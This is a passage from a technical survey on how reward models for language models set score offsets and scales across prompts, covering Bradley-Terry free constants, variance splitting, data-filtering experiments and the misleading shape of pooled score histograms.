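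These comparisons rely on attributes that everyone faces and assume that two groups value them alike. For reward models, one could similarly assume that some flaw, such as a wrong date, lowers utility by the same amount on every prompt, then estimate relative noise from how reliably annotators prefer responses without it. The assumption seems shaky, since a wrong date matters more in a history answer than in a recipe, and preference labels alone can't confirm it.

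The logistic function is also an assumption, and it affects the tails of the score distribution. Sun and colleagues also give the version with Gaussian errors, known as the Thurstone model. If units are chosen so that a 75% preference corresponds to a gap of 1 in both models, a 99% preference corresponds to a gap of 4.2 under Bradley-Terry and 3.4 under Thurstone, and a 99.9% preference to gaps of 6.3 and 4.6. The same choice rates therefore give more stretched-out scores under Bradley-Terry. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, so any increasing transformation of the true reward will do. This is true for best-of-n selection, but not for exponential tilting or for judging whether a score distribution is heavy-tailed.

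### Labels that never conflict

So far, the annotators have disagreed often enough to determine the size of the gap. If they always choose the same response, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, from 0.20 at a gap of 1.5 to 0.049 at 3 and 0.0025 at 6, and never reaches a minimum. More generally, once a reward model ranks every training pair correctly, multiplying all its scores by any number above 1 lowers the loss.

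Fang and colleagues state the necessary and sufficient condition for a finite best fit, which Ford proved in 1957. For every way of dividing the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other. An item that wins all its comparisons violates this condition, and its estimated score goes to infinity. Most preference data violate it because a pair with a single label has one winner and one loser. Fan and colleagues' web-text data also violate it because the true continuation always wins.

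Real reward models have finite scores because one network has to fit many similar pairs whose labels sometimes conflict, and because training stops. A large network can still fit much of its training set, and then the scale depends on the training recipe. In the simplest case, where gradient descent acts directly on the two scores, the gap between them eventually grows with the logarithm of training time, so each doubling of training time adds about 0.7. A penalty on the size of the scores stops the growth. If one adds c times the sum of the two squared scores to the loss for a pair whose labels always agree, the gap that minimizes the loss is 3.4 for c = 0.01 and 1.6 for c = 0.1, regardless of how much better the winning response is.

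Score gaps don't grow at the same rate on every prompt. A pair's prediction error, σ(−gap), is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) show that the size of the pair's gradient in the final score layer equals this error times the distance between the network's internal representations of the two responses. For the network as a whole, that product is an upper bound. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, gradients still grew with distance. On RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients, since a correct solution and a wrong one can differ by a single step.

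In the score layer, distance affects the gap more strongly than it affects the gradient. One gradient step changes a pair's gap in proportion to the prediction error times the square of the distance, so with the same prediction error, the gap grows a quarter as fast for a pair with half the distance. Reasoning prompts may therefore finish training with a smaller scale than chat or safety prompts, even if their quality differences are as large and their labels as consistent. To counter this imbalance, Xie and colleagues divide each pair's loss by its distance, relative to a running average. This improved accuracy on the reasoning category by more than 5%, but it would also change the scales, so a researcher comparing histograms from two reward models should check whether either model was trained with this weighting.

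Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, studied why scores grow during training. The score is the product of the length of the score layer's weight vector, the length of the hidden state, and the cosine of the angle between them. In their models the weight vector kept a length of about 1, while the distance between the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses grew throughout training. The variance of that distance also grew, and its distribution had a long right tail. They consider the uneven lengths of the hidden states the main cause of poor generalization to new data. The evidence is partly indirect. A loss that pushes the scores apart harder gave lower accuracy than plain Bradley-Terry in all their tests, but dividing the gap by the size of the scores also did worse, so some of the growth apparently carries useful information.

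### What pins the offset

To fix the constants during training, one has to add something to the loss that changes when c(x) does. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small multiple of

(r(x,y⁺) + r(x,y⁻))².

The penalty is smallest when the midpoint of the pair's scores is zero. Shifting both scores by the same amount doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss, so the penalty can set the offset without affecting the gap. In the earlier example, scores of 2.0 and 0.5 become 0.75 and −0.75, as do −3.0 and −4.5.

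They needed this because they were combining several reward models, for example by taking the lowest of their scores. If one model's constant for a prompt is five points below the others', the lowest score nearly always comes from that model, so the others rarely affect the result. The penalty fixes this by forcing every model to the same midpoint, but it also removes any information the offsets contained about which prompts have better responses. It sets the midpoint of the training responses' scores to zero, which is not the same as setting mu(x), the mean score under the reference policy, to zero. If the training responses came from weaker models, mu(x) will tend to be above zero, and by more on prompts where the reference policy most outperforms those models.

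Fan and colleagues cite this penalty but use a different one, which squares each score separately. The two are related by

a² + b² = ½(a + b)² + ½(a − b)².

The first term on the right fixes the midpoint, as before, and the second shrinks the gap. For annotators who agree 82% of the time, a penalty weight of 0.1 on the sum of squares reduces the optimal gap from 1.5 to about 0.96. Fan and colleagues wanted both effects because they worried that noisy labels would inflate the scores and produce heavy tails, which best-of-n selection would exploit.

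In their ablation, the best average gain on the second version of RewardBench was 7.7 points with the penalty and 6.4 without. They also used each reward model to select the best of n answers to grade-school math problems, with n up to 32. The model trained without the penalty did best at small n and then got worse, ending below random selection, while the other improved until it leveled off. But best-of-n compares answers to the same problem, so changing the offset or uniformly changing the scale can't alter its choices. The benefit must come from a better ranking within each prompt, probably because the penalty limits overfitting. The experiment gives a reason to use the penalty, but it isn't evidence that the scores became comparable across prompts.

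Another option is to have people rate each response separately, say from 1 to 5, and train the model to predict the rating by minimizing (r(x,y) − rating)². Adding c(x) to the scores then raises the loss. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that models trained on such labels, like their own classifier for factual consistency, have no free constant and can be combined without adjustment. The scores are also measured in rating points rather than in units of labeller noise, since random errors average out in the prediction. But scores are comparable across prompts only if raters use the scale the same way for every prompt. If they give a 5 to the best answer one could expect to a given question, the offsets are still relative to the prompt.

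Labels on single responses don't help in this way if they come from ordinary preference pairs. One loss that Hong and colleagues tested adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss, which train the model to classify each chosen response as positive and each rejected one as negative. These terms fix the offset, but every pair supplies one positive and one negative label, whatever its overall quality, so the best midpoint between the two scores is zero for every prompt, as with the penalty on the squared sum.

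Comparisons across prompts would add the missing edges to the graph. If the responses to each prompt are already linked to one another, P − 1 well-placed comparisons between prompts are enough to connect all P prompts, which leaves only one free constant for the whole dataset. Sun and colleagues find no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt and argue that comparisons across prompts can make better training data.

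Connecting the graph doesn't make the offsets precise, however. Even if all the gaps within prompts are known, estimating the difference between two prompts' offsets with a standard error of 0.2 takes at least 100 choices between responses to those prompts. A network may need far fewer per pair of prompts because it can pool information from similar prompts. A more fundamental problem is that annotators need a common standard to judge whether a proof is better than a limerick, such as how well each response serves its own user, and the offsets will depend on the standard they use. If labeller noise differs between prompts, in general no single set of scores can match the choice rates both within and across prompts.

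Many projects instead shift all scores by the same number, either after training or through the loss. Rafailov and colleagues describe earlier work as normalizing rewards to an average of zero "for all x", but their formula averages over prompts as well as responses, so it sets only one constant. Subtracting each prompt's own mean after training is a different operation, and a choice about standardization. Hong and colleagues penalize the square of the average score in each training batch. They write the gradient of this penalty as proportional to each response's own score, which would pull outliers toward zero. But differentiating the formula gives the same gradient for every score in the batch, equal to the batch average divided by the number of pairs.

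Because batches are random, the penalty acts weakly on individual prompts. Its expected value includes the variance of the pair midpoints divided by the batch size. The largest penalty weight that Hong and colleagues tried in their main comparison was 0.01. With 100 pairs per batch, this gives the variance an effective weight of only 0.0001.

The method did make the lengths of the hidden states more uniform, and it raised accuracy on the hardest comparisons in RM-Bench, another benchmark of preference pairs, from 47.8% to 55.7%. Accuracy on the easiest ones fell from 88.4% to 81.9%, and overall accuracy barely changed. A global shift turns the four scores in the example into 3.25 and 1.75 for the first prompt and −1.75 and −3.25 for the second, so the offsets of the two prompts are still five points apart.

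## Measuring how scores vary between and within prompts

The loss is the same for any offset, so one can find a trained reward model's offsets only by sampling responses and scoring them. The result depends on the policy as well as the reward model, because a stronger policy writes better responses and gets a higher mean score on the same prompt. One therefore first fixes everything that affects the responses: the policy, the temperature, the system prompt and the length limit. One then samples m responses independently for each prompt and scores them. The mean and standard deviation of these scores are the estimates of mu(x) and s(x), with m − 1 in the denominator of the variance.

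If the temperature changes later, no single number can correct all the old estimates. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives the algebra for language-model evaluations. Fixing the model and the temperature removes their average effects from the variance, but both settings also affect some items more than others, and those interactions remain. For example, a higher temperature may ruin many proofs but hardly affect small talk, which would change the offsets relative to one another.

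A standard reward model gives a text the same score every time, apart from rounding. A language model judge that samples its ratings can rate the same text differently each time, so its within-prompt variance includes this randomness. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two such judges rate responses to 29 questions over 50 trials, and attributed 44.7% of the variance in ratings to the judges' randomness. Averaging several ratings of each response reduces this noise.

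### Splitting the variance

If one pools equal numbers of scores from many prompts, the variance of the pool is the sum of two parts:

Var(r) = V_B + V_W.

V_B is the variance of mu(x) across prompts, and V_W is the average of s(x)². The between-prompt variance share is V_B / (V_B + V_W). Statisticians call it the intraclass correlation, because it equals the correlation between the scores of two random responses to the same prompt.

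The difference between two scores has variance 2V_W if the responses answer the same prompt and 2(V_W + V_B) if they answer different prompts. When half the total variance is between prompts, the typical gap is 1.4 times as large across prompts as within them. Sun and colleagues base their case for cross-prompt comparisons on this larger gap. It should make annotators' labels more consistent if scores are Gaussian within each prompt. Their argument holds only if V_B consists of real differences in quality, and pairwise training doesn't ensure this.

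Averaging the sample variances of all prompts gives an unbiased estimate of V_W. The variance of the sample means, however, overestimates V_B, because each mean has a sampling error with variance s(x)²/m. On average,

variance of sample means = V_B + V_W/m.

Suppose V_W is 1 and V_B is 0.5, so the true share is 33%. With four responses per prompt, the variance of the sample means is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Dividing this by the total variance of 1.5 gives a share of 50%. With only two responses per prompt, sampling noise alone would produce a share of 50% even if all prompts had the same true mean. The remedy is to subtract the noise:

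estimate of V_B = variance of sample means − (average sample variance)/m.

This is a one-way random-effects analysis of variance. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses it to separate real differences between AI agent configurations from run-to-run noise, and also gives the reliability of a mean, which is the fraction of the variance of the sample means that is real:

reliability = m · share / (1 + (m − 1) · share).

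In the example, the reliability is 0.67 at m = 4 and 0.94 at m = 32, so a third of the variation among the four-sample means is noise.

The corrected estimate can be slightly negative if the true V_B is near zero. Rounding it up to zero would bias an average over several datasets. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole prompts, since responses to one prompt aren't independent draws from the pool.

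To estimate the share, it is better to use many prompts than many responses per prompt. With 2,000 Gaussian scores, equal scales and a true share of one third, the standard error is about 0.02 for 500 prompts with four responses each, and about 0.04 for about 60 prompts with 32 responses each. But four responses are far too few to estimate the scale of any single prompt.

### Noise in the estimated scales

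For Gaussian scores, the relative error of an estimated s(x) is about

1/√(2(m − 1)),

or 27% at m = 8 and 13% at m = 32. Suppose that every prompt has a scale of exactly 1. With eight responses per prompt, 95% of the estimates fall between 0.49 and 1.51, so a histogram of them would suggest that scales differ by a factor of three. With 32 responses, the range is 0.75 to 1.25.

An approximate correction subtracts the squared relative error of the estimates from their squared relative spread. At m = 8 the relative error is about 27%, so if the estimates have a standard deviation of 40% of their mean, the true scales have a standard deviation of about √(0.40² − 0.27²), or 30% of their mean.

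Scores with heavier tails give noisier estimates. For a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall exponentially, the relative error at m = 32 is about 20% instead of 13%. One can check the estimates without assuming a distribution by splitting each prompt's responses into two random halves, estimating s(x) from each half, and correlating the two sets of estimates across prompts. If the correlation is near zero, the apparent variation in scale is mostly noise.

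### Variance shares in released reward models

Developers also use reward models to filter training data. They score a large pool of responses and keep the highest-scoring ones regardless of prompt, so the offsets affect the selection. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) introduces a test for this use and measures the variance shares of eighteen released scorers. Its main analysis covers six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, three trained on pairwise preferences and three on ratings of single responses.

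They compared the scores with two sets of human helpfulness ratings, both on a scale from 0 to 4. They used 378 prompts from the validation set of HelpSteer, each with four responses, and one person rated each response. The validation set of its successor, HelpSteer2, has 519 prompts with two responses each, and each rating is the average of three people's ratings.

| Reward model | Learned from | Share, HelpSteer2 | Share with a generic prompt, HelpSteer2 | Correlation of prompt means, real and generic prompt, HelpSteer2 | Share, HelpSteer | Change in selected helpfulness after centering, HelpSteer |
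|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | pairs | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.56 | −0.33 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | pairs | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.65 | −0.26 |
| Tulu-3-8B | pairs | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.61 | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM-8B | ratings | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.49 | −0.13 |
| URM-8B | ratings | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.58 | −0.15 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | ratings | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.45 | −0.07 |

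On HelpSteer2, the six shares range from 0.34 to 0.64, while the share for human ratings of the same responses is −0.01 (95% interval −0.11 to 0.10). On the much larger training set of 10,160 prompts, the share for human ratings is 0.02. The reward models' average scores therefore differ between prompts in a way that the average human ratings barely do.

These offsets may not be arbitrary. The HelpSteer2 raters judged the two responses to a prompt one after the other, and may have rated each relative to the other. In the training set, the helpfulness ratings of two responses to the same prompt have a correlation of −0.08. The same raters' scores for response complexity have a between-prompt share of 0.64. The raters could use one scale for all prompts when judging complexity, so the near-zero correlation for helpfulness may come from how they understood the question.

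On HelpSteer, where people rated the responses independently, the between-prompt share is 0.26 for human ratings and 0.45 to 0.65 for the eighteen scorers. Part of this gap is measurement error, because noise in a single person's ratings lowers the human share. Dividing by the reliability of a rating raises it to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on which reliability estimate from HelpSteer2 one uses. The scores of some reward models may therefore vary little more between prompts than response quality does.

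Other label sets give a very different baseline. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, analyzed 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare language models. The between-prompt share was 81% for the reference labels and 74% for a GPT-5 judge's scores. A reward model's share of 60% can therefore be called high or low only in comparison with the share for labels of the same responses.

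Free constants can't be the main reason for the large shares in the table, since the reward models trained on ratings have large shares too. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also prompted Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 to rate each response with a digit, and the two models had shares of 0.46 and 0.50 on HelpSteer2.

A reward model's share also depends on choices that have little to do with the model. Leaving out multi-turn conversations lowered Tulu-3's share on HelpSteer2 from 0.64 to 0.45. Removing the end-of-sequence marker from the chat template raised URM's share from 0.34 to 0.57. Replacing scores with their ranks in the pool raised DPA-Mistral's share from 0.57 to 0.68, although it doesn't change the order of any two responses.

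### The generic-prompt test

To find out where the shares come from, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored every response again with its real prompt replaced by one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond.", so that scores could differ only because of the responses. On HelpSteer2 the shares stayed between 0.44 and 0.59. Responses to the same prompt share a topic and often a format, which is apparently enough to give them similar scores. Length explains little of this similarity, since adjusting for the logarithm of length changed no share by more than 0.05.

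The prompt means changed considerably when a generic prompt replaced the real ones. The correlation between the means under the real and generic prompts was 0.81 for Tulu-3 but below 0.15 for Skywork-Llama and URM. On HelpSteer, the correlation between a reward model's prompt means and the human ones was 0.40 to 0.58 with the real prompts and −0.03 to 0.15 with the generic one. Similarity between responses to the same prompt can therefore produce a large between-prompt share by itself, but a reward model needs the real prompts to match human raters on which prompts got better responses. Some of the drop may occur because the generic prompt is an unusual input for these models.

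In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) split a reward into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that doesn't. They argue that ordinary training, which only widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses, overlooks the prompt.

### Selection with and without the offsets

The main experiment in *Poolwise* tests whether the offsets are useful. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled the 1,512 HelpSteer responses, kept the 30% that each reward model scored highest, and averaged the human ratings of those 454 responses. The average ranged from 3.20 to 3.33 across the six models. Random selection gives 2.83, and selecting by the human ratings themselves gives 3.73.

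They then centered the scores. For each prompt they sampled twelve new responses, six from each of two small language models, and subtracted the mean score of these twelve from the scores of the rated responses. Centering leaves the order of responses to each prompt unchanged, so any effect on the selection comes from the offsets. It made the selection worse for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, and every confidence interval excluded zero. These losses are 14% to 74% of the gain over random selection. Centering replaced 23% to 50% of the selected responses. The responses it added had average ratings of 2.65 to 2.92, compared with 3.15 to 3.31 for those it removed.

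Noise in the estimated means doesn't explain this result, because their reliability was 96% to 98%. Shrinking the means toward the overall average to correct for the remaining noise made almost no difference. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used half of the prompts to choose what fraction of the mean to subtract for the other half, the best fraction was zero in eleven of twelve cases. A regression that weighted the mean and the deviation from it separately didn't clearly improve on raw scores either.

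Results on two other tasks mostly agree. On IFEval, which has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, selected responses followed the instructions 6 to 11 percentage points less often with centering. On a task of summarizing 500 news articles, centering reduced how much of the reference content the selected summaries covered for five of the six reward models, though one of these declines was within the margin of error.

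Such a loss is expected when quality really differs between prompts and the scores partly track it. On IFEval, all six responses passed for 218 prompts and all six failed for 54. A filter that ignores the offsets has to accept the least bad failures on those 54 prompts as readily as the best passes on other prompts.

The correlations of 0.40 to 0.58 with human means on HelpSteer overstate how much information the offsets contain, because both means come from the same four responses, so one excellent response raises both. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore also correlated the mean score of two responses with the mean rating of the other two, and got 0.22 to 0.31. The human ratings of the two halves correlate with each other at only 0.38, so the reward models recover a large part of what is predictable. On HelpSteer2 the same test gives correlations within 0.08 of zero, as expected when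 the ratings have no prompt-level differences to predict. But on a set of Reddit posts, where the votes on two halves of the replies correlate at 0.54, the reward models' correlations were only 0.00 to 0.09. The offsets are informative on some datasets and nearly useless on others, even though a histogram would show that they vary widely on all of them.

### Matched training with correct, permuted and omitted means

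Released reward models differ in data, size and recipe, so Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained their own. For a group of responses to one prompt, the squared error between scores and ratings splits exactly into two terms:

loss = (error in deviations from the prompt mean) + (mean score − mean rating)².

The second term fixes the offset. The experiment compared three versions of the same network. One was trained with the correct mean ratings, one with mean ratings permuted across prompts, and one without the second term, so its offset was as unconstrained as in Bradley-Terry training. All three used the same data, initialization and number of updates, and each was trained with five random seeds and at two sizes, 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Training used 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each, and testing used another 1,123 prompts.

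At 1.7 billion parameters, the top 30% of test responses had a mean rating of 3.35 with correct means, 3.23 with permuted means and 3.23 with the term omitted, compared with 2.85 for random selection. The corresponding ratings for the smaller network were 3.30, 3.18 and 3.20. Correct means gave the highest rating for every seed at both sizes. The networks without the mean term were best at ordering two responses to the same prompt (76.1% accuracy, compared with 75.3% for correct means at the larger size), so a benchmark that only compares responses within prompts would have led to choosing the worse filter.

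A related experiment, which trained the three versions on 6,667 HelpSteer2 pairs, is more informative about free offsets. Centering the scores of the version without a mean term lowered the quality of the responses it selected on HelpSteer from 3.18 to 3.02. The offsets it learned therefore helped to pick better responses, even though its loss did not reward good offsets. Correct targets raised the quality of selection with raw scores only slightly further, to 3.22.

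In the same experiment, a network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss ordered responses within prompts about as well as the one with correct means (66.8% against 68.1%), but the responses it selected had a mean rating of 3.04, which was 0.18 lower. On HelpSteer, offsets also made up a larger share of the variance with Bradley-Terry training (0.71) than with regression on the ratings (0.45). Different training settings account for some of this difference, since the Bradley-Terry share was 0.60 with the regression's settings. Across the five seeds, the share ranged from 0.56 to 0.81 with Bradley-Terry training and from 0.43 to 0.48 with regression, which fits the idea that the pairwise loss leaves part of the offset to chance.

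These experiments have some weaknesses. The permuted and omitted versions used training settings chosen for the version with correct means, which may have disadvantaged them. In the pair-trained experiment, retraining the same configuration gave a network that ordered only 81% to 85% of within-prompt pairs the same way as the original, though the ranking of the three versions held. Better filtering also did not produce a better model in a preliminary test. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned language models on data selected by raw and by centered scores, a judge preferred neither result.

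### The case against comparing scores across prompts

Many researchers would not expect offsets to be useful. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes Bradley-Terry scores as meaningful only within one prompt, and argues that a reward should be calibrated, so that about 80% of responses scored 0.8 are correct whatever the prompt. *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats an offset associated with the prompt template as a bias. According to Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, its method learns this offset and subtracts it before optimizing the policy.

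In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether scores are comparable across prompts. They trained a reward model on 186,000 responses from real conversations, each labeled with one of four levels of user satisfaction that a language model inferred from the conversation. On 948 held-out responses to different prompts, it ranked satisfying responses above unsatisfying ones more accurately than several reward models trained on preference pairs. But the test labels came from nearly the same procedure as the training labels, which gave their model an advantage. In the HelpSteer test, the responses it selected had a mean rating of 3.24, within the range of the six main reward models, and centering lowered that mean by 0.17 points.

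The objection that scores are "meaningful only within one prompt" is correct about what the pairwise loss guarantees, but too strong as a description of trained networks. Still, a developer who needs one threshold for all prompts shouldn't rely on training happening to make scores comparable across prompts, and the Bradley-Terry results above suggest that absolute labels would help.

### Predicting a prompt's mean from its text

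In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the offsets for new prompts, which would be impossible if the offsets were random noise. They studied three reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, using 4,000 prompts, 1,000 each from general chat, instruction following, math and coding. Five language models from the Llama and Gemma families answered every prompt 32 times at temperature 1.0. They estimated mu(x) as the average score of the 32 responses.

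Their predictor uses only the prompt. An off-the-shelf network turns the prompt into a list of 1,024 numbers, and a linear regression predicts the mean score from these. They fitted a separate regression for each combination of language model and reward model on half of the prompts and tested it on the other half. The regressions explained between 22% and 59% of the variance of the prompt means. Noise in the 32-sample means can explain little of the rest. If half of the score variance lies between prompts, as in many of the *Poolwise* measurements, then 97% of the variance of such means comes from true differences between prompts.

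Some of this success reflects only differences between the four categories. Within math, the regression explained between 19% and 34% of the variance for OpenAssistant-RM, but almost nothing for GRM-2B-RM with four of the five language models. For one of them, it did worse than predicting the category average. It had almost no predictive value for InternLM-RM on instruction following, but it explained 51% to 61% of the variance for GRM-2B-RM on coding prompts.

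Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran a similar regression on HelpSteer2 and explained only 7% to 31% of the variance. They had about 500 prompts with two responses each. If half of the variance in scores is between prompts, only 67% of the variance in two-response means comes from differences between prompts, so their lower figures are compatible with those of Hasanaliyev and colleagues.

Because of the free constant, Hasanaliyev and colleagues had no theoretical reason to expect predictable means. They suggest two explanations, which they call speculation. Preference datasets have many prompts with few responses each, which may push a network toward a single scale that works for all prompts. Annotators also tend to reject some kinds of response, such as refusals, whatever the prompt, so a network may learn to always give them low scores.

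Both explanations fit the earlier point that a network applies a learned penalty, such as one for factual errors, to every prompt. This would also explain why the networks without a mean term in their loss learned useful offsets.

An offset can be predictable without containing information about quality. For example, if a reward model added three points to every response to a French prompt, its offsets would be highly predictable but useless for comparing responses in different languages. Hasanaliyev and colleagues didn't compare their prompt means with human ratings, so their regression results don't show whether the offsets reflect quality. The evidence that offsets are partly useful comes from the selection experiments.

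### Two parts of the offset

Averaging the earlier formula for a score over the policy's responses gives

mu(x) = ū(x)/tau(x) + c(x),

where ū(x) is their average utility, and tau(x) and c(x) are the labeller noise and the free constant, as before. A low mean can have three causes. The policy may do badly on the prompt, the annotators may have disagreed a lot about prompts of that kind, or the network may have settled on a low constant. Scores from a single policy can't distinguish between them.

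Scores from two policies on the same prompt can be compared, up to a point. The constant is the same for both, so the difference between their mean scores depends only on how much better one does on that prompt, in units of labeller noise. Hasanaliyev and colleagues relied on this in their routing experiment, where they sent each prompt to the language model with the highest predicted mean score after adjusting for cost. This got better scores for the same cost than sending all prompts to one model or assigning them at random. Only differences between models on the same prompt affect this choice, so the predictions must contain some information about how well each model does. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, where there is no free constant.

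One way to look for the constant itself is to score the same reply under every prompt, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did with a polite sentence that promises to help. If a reward model adds a constant to all its scores for a prompt, the fixed reply's score should rise and fall with the prompt's mean. Across HelpSteer2 prompts, the correlations between the two were 0.26, 0.34 and 0.40 for the three reward models trained on pairs, and −0.30, −0.01 and 0.18 for the three trained on ratings. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if pairwise training leaves a constant in each prompt's scores, but six reward models is a small sample, and a promise to help is a better answer to some prompts than to others.

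mu(x) depends heavily on the policy that supplies the responses, as well as on the prompt. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski centered scores using six responses from Qwen3-1.7B instead of six from Llama-3.2-3B, the selected responses differed, and the loss of helpfulness was larger for all six reward models. For URM, the loss was 0.24 points with Qwen and 0.14 with Llama. Anyone who reports offsets should therefore name the policy and measure the offsets again after training changes it.

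For prompts with checkable answers, a researcher can also compare mu(x) with the policy's pass rate. If two prompts have the same pass rate but their mean scores are three points apart, most of the gap probably comes from the constant, or from aspects of the responses that the checker ignores. Open-ended prompts would need human ratings on a common scale, and the zero share on HelpSteer2 suggests such ratings are hard to collect.

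## Reading a pooled histogram as a mixture of prompts

A histogram of scores from many prompts adds up one curve per prompt. If w(x) is the fraction of the scores that come from prompt x, and p_x(r) is the density of that prompt's own scores, the pooled density is

p(r) = Σ w(x) · p_x(r),

where the sum runs over prompts. The offset mu(x) slides a prompt's curve left or right. The scale s(x) stretches the curve and lowers its peak, so that the area under it stays the same. Neither one changes the shape of that prompt's own distribution, but both change the shape of the sum.

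### What offsets and scales do to the shape

Suppose a histogram pools equal numbers of scores from two kinds of prompt, and the scores for each kind are Gaussian with mean 0 but have standard deviations of 0.5 and 2. The pooled histogram has a narrow peak on a wide base, which no Gaussian fits. A common summary of this shape is excess kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the squared variance, minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian and positive when a few distant scores supply much of the variance. In this example it is 2.34, even though the scores for each prompt are exactly Gaussian.

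Offsets can have the opposite effect. If half the prompts have a mean score of −2 and half have a mean of +2, all with a standard deviation of 1, the pooled scores have an excess kurtosis of −1.28. Most scores then lie about one pooled standard deviation from the center, and almost none lie beyond three. The table gives these two pools and three others, all made of prompts with Gaussian scores.

| Pool | Pooled s.d. | Skewness | Excess kurtosis | Scores more than 3 s.d. above the pooled mean |
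|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means follow a Gaussian with s.d. 3; every prompt has s.d. 1 | 3.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.13% |
| Equal means; s.d. 0.5 or 2 | 1.46 | 0 | 2.34 | 0.72% |
| Means −2 or +2; s.d. 1 | 2.24 | 0 | −1.28 | 0.00006% |
| Mean 0 for 95% of prompts and +5 for 5%; s.d. 1 | 1.48 | 1.65 | 4.44 | 3.1% |
| Mean −1 with s.d. 2, or mean +1 with s.d. 1 | 1.87 | −0.69 | 0.39 | 0.02% |

For Gaussian prompts with equal means, the excess kurtosis of the pool is

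3 · Var(s²) / (average of s²)²,

which is never negative. Unequal scales can therefore only add kurtosis. For Gaussian prompts with equal scales it is

share² · (excess kurtosis of the prompt means),

where the share is the between-prompt variance share. This can have either sign. Means in two equal groups have an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible value, while a few outlying prompts give a large positive one. If the means themselves follow a Gaussian, the pool is exactly Gaussian too, only wider. In the table's first row, 90% of the variance lies between prompts, and nothing about the histogram's shape gives this away.

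Counting humps doesn't help much either. Two groups of equal size and standard deviation produce two humps only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. With hundreds of prompts and a smooth spread of means, the humps merge into one.

Skewness has a less obvious source. Writing d for a prompt's mean minus the pooled mean, the third central moment of a pool of symmetric prompts is

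average of d³ + 3 · average of (d · s²).

The second term is a covariance. If prompts with low means also have large scales, the pool has a long left tail even though no individual prompt does, as in the last row of the table. DPO's implicit rewards have this pattern built in, because a larger scale lowers a prompt's mean under the reference policy.

### What a pooled tail permits one to infer

The chance that a pooled score exceeds t is the weighted average of the chances for each prompt. One prompt can't contribute more than the total, so

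P_x(r > t) ≤ P(r > t) / w(x).

If the pooled scores have a light upper tail, so do the scores for every prompt with positive weight, because a heavy upper tail for any one prompt would make the pooled tail heavy too.

The inference is valid, but dividing by w(x) weakens the bound. In a pool of 1,000 equally weighted prompts where one score in 100,000 exceeds 5, the inequality allows as many as 1% of the responses to a single prompt to exceed 5. Offsets can also hide a tail. If a prompt's mean is −8, a response that scores six points above it gets −2, which may be in the middle of the histogram, but best-of-n would still pick that response. The inequality gives no guarantee for prompts outside the pool.

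Conversely, a pooled histogram can look heavy-tailed even when no single prompt's scores are. A mixture of finitely many Gaussians always has a light tail, because far enough out, the prompts with the largest scale dominate and their scores fall off like any Gaussian. But the data may not extend that far.

The usual diagnostic is the Hill estimator, which divides each of the k highest scores by the (k+1)th highest and averages the logarithms of these ratios. If the probability that a score exceeds t falls as t^(−α), the estimate stays near 1/α over a range of k. For a light tail, it keeps falling toward zero as k shrinks.

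Suppose each prompt's scores are Gaussian with mean 0, and the standard deviation is 1 for 90% of prompts, 2 for 9% and 4 for 1%. When the scores are pooled, the expected Hill estimate is 0.29 for both the top 3.8% and the top 0.95% of scores, and 0.26 for the top 0.37%. This near-plateau would suggest a power law with α between 3 and 4. For a single Gaussian, the estimate would fall from 0.19 to 0.10 over the same range. The mixture's estimate eventually falls to 0.16 for the top 0.02%, but in a sample of 30,000 scores that is only six scores, too few to show the drop.

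Checking which prompts produced the extreme scores is more informative than any of these plots. In this example, the 90% of prompts with a standard deviation of 1 supply less than 1% of the scores above 4, so that tail describes a minority of prompts. Offsets also affect which prompts supply the top scores. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted each prompt's mean score on HelpSteer, the third of prompts with the best-rated responses lost 29 to 102 of the 454 places in the top 30%, depending on the reward model.

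The Hill estimator also depends on where zero is, because it uses ratios of scores. Pairwise training leaves the offset of reward scores free, so this is a problem even in a Hill plot for a single prompt. For the top 1% of a standard Gaussian, the expected estimate is 0.13. Adding 10 to every score lowers it to 0.03, and subtracting 2 raises it to about 0.6. A true power law would give the same estimate after any shift, but only in the limit of an infinitely large sample.

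Hsu and colleagues avoid the arbitrary zero point by measuring how far each response's score falls below the maximum of their bounded scores. They derive their tail index κ by assuming that the probability of a score within u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ). The result still depends on how one rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1.

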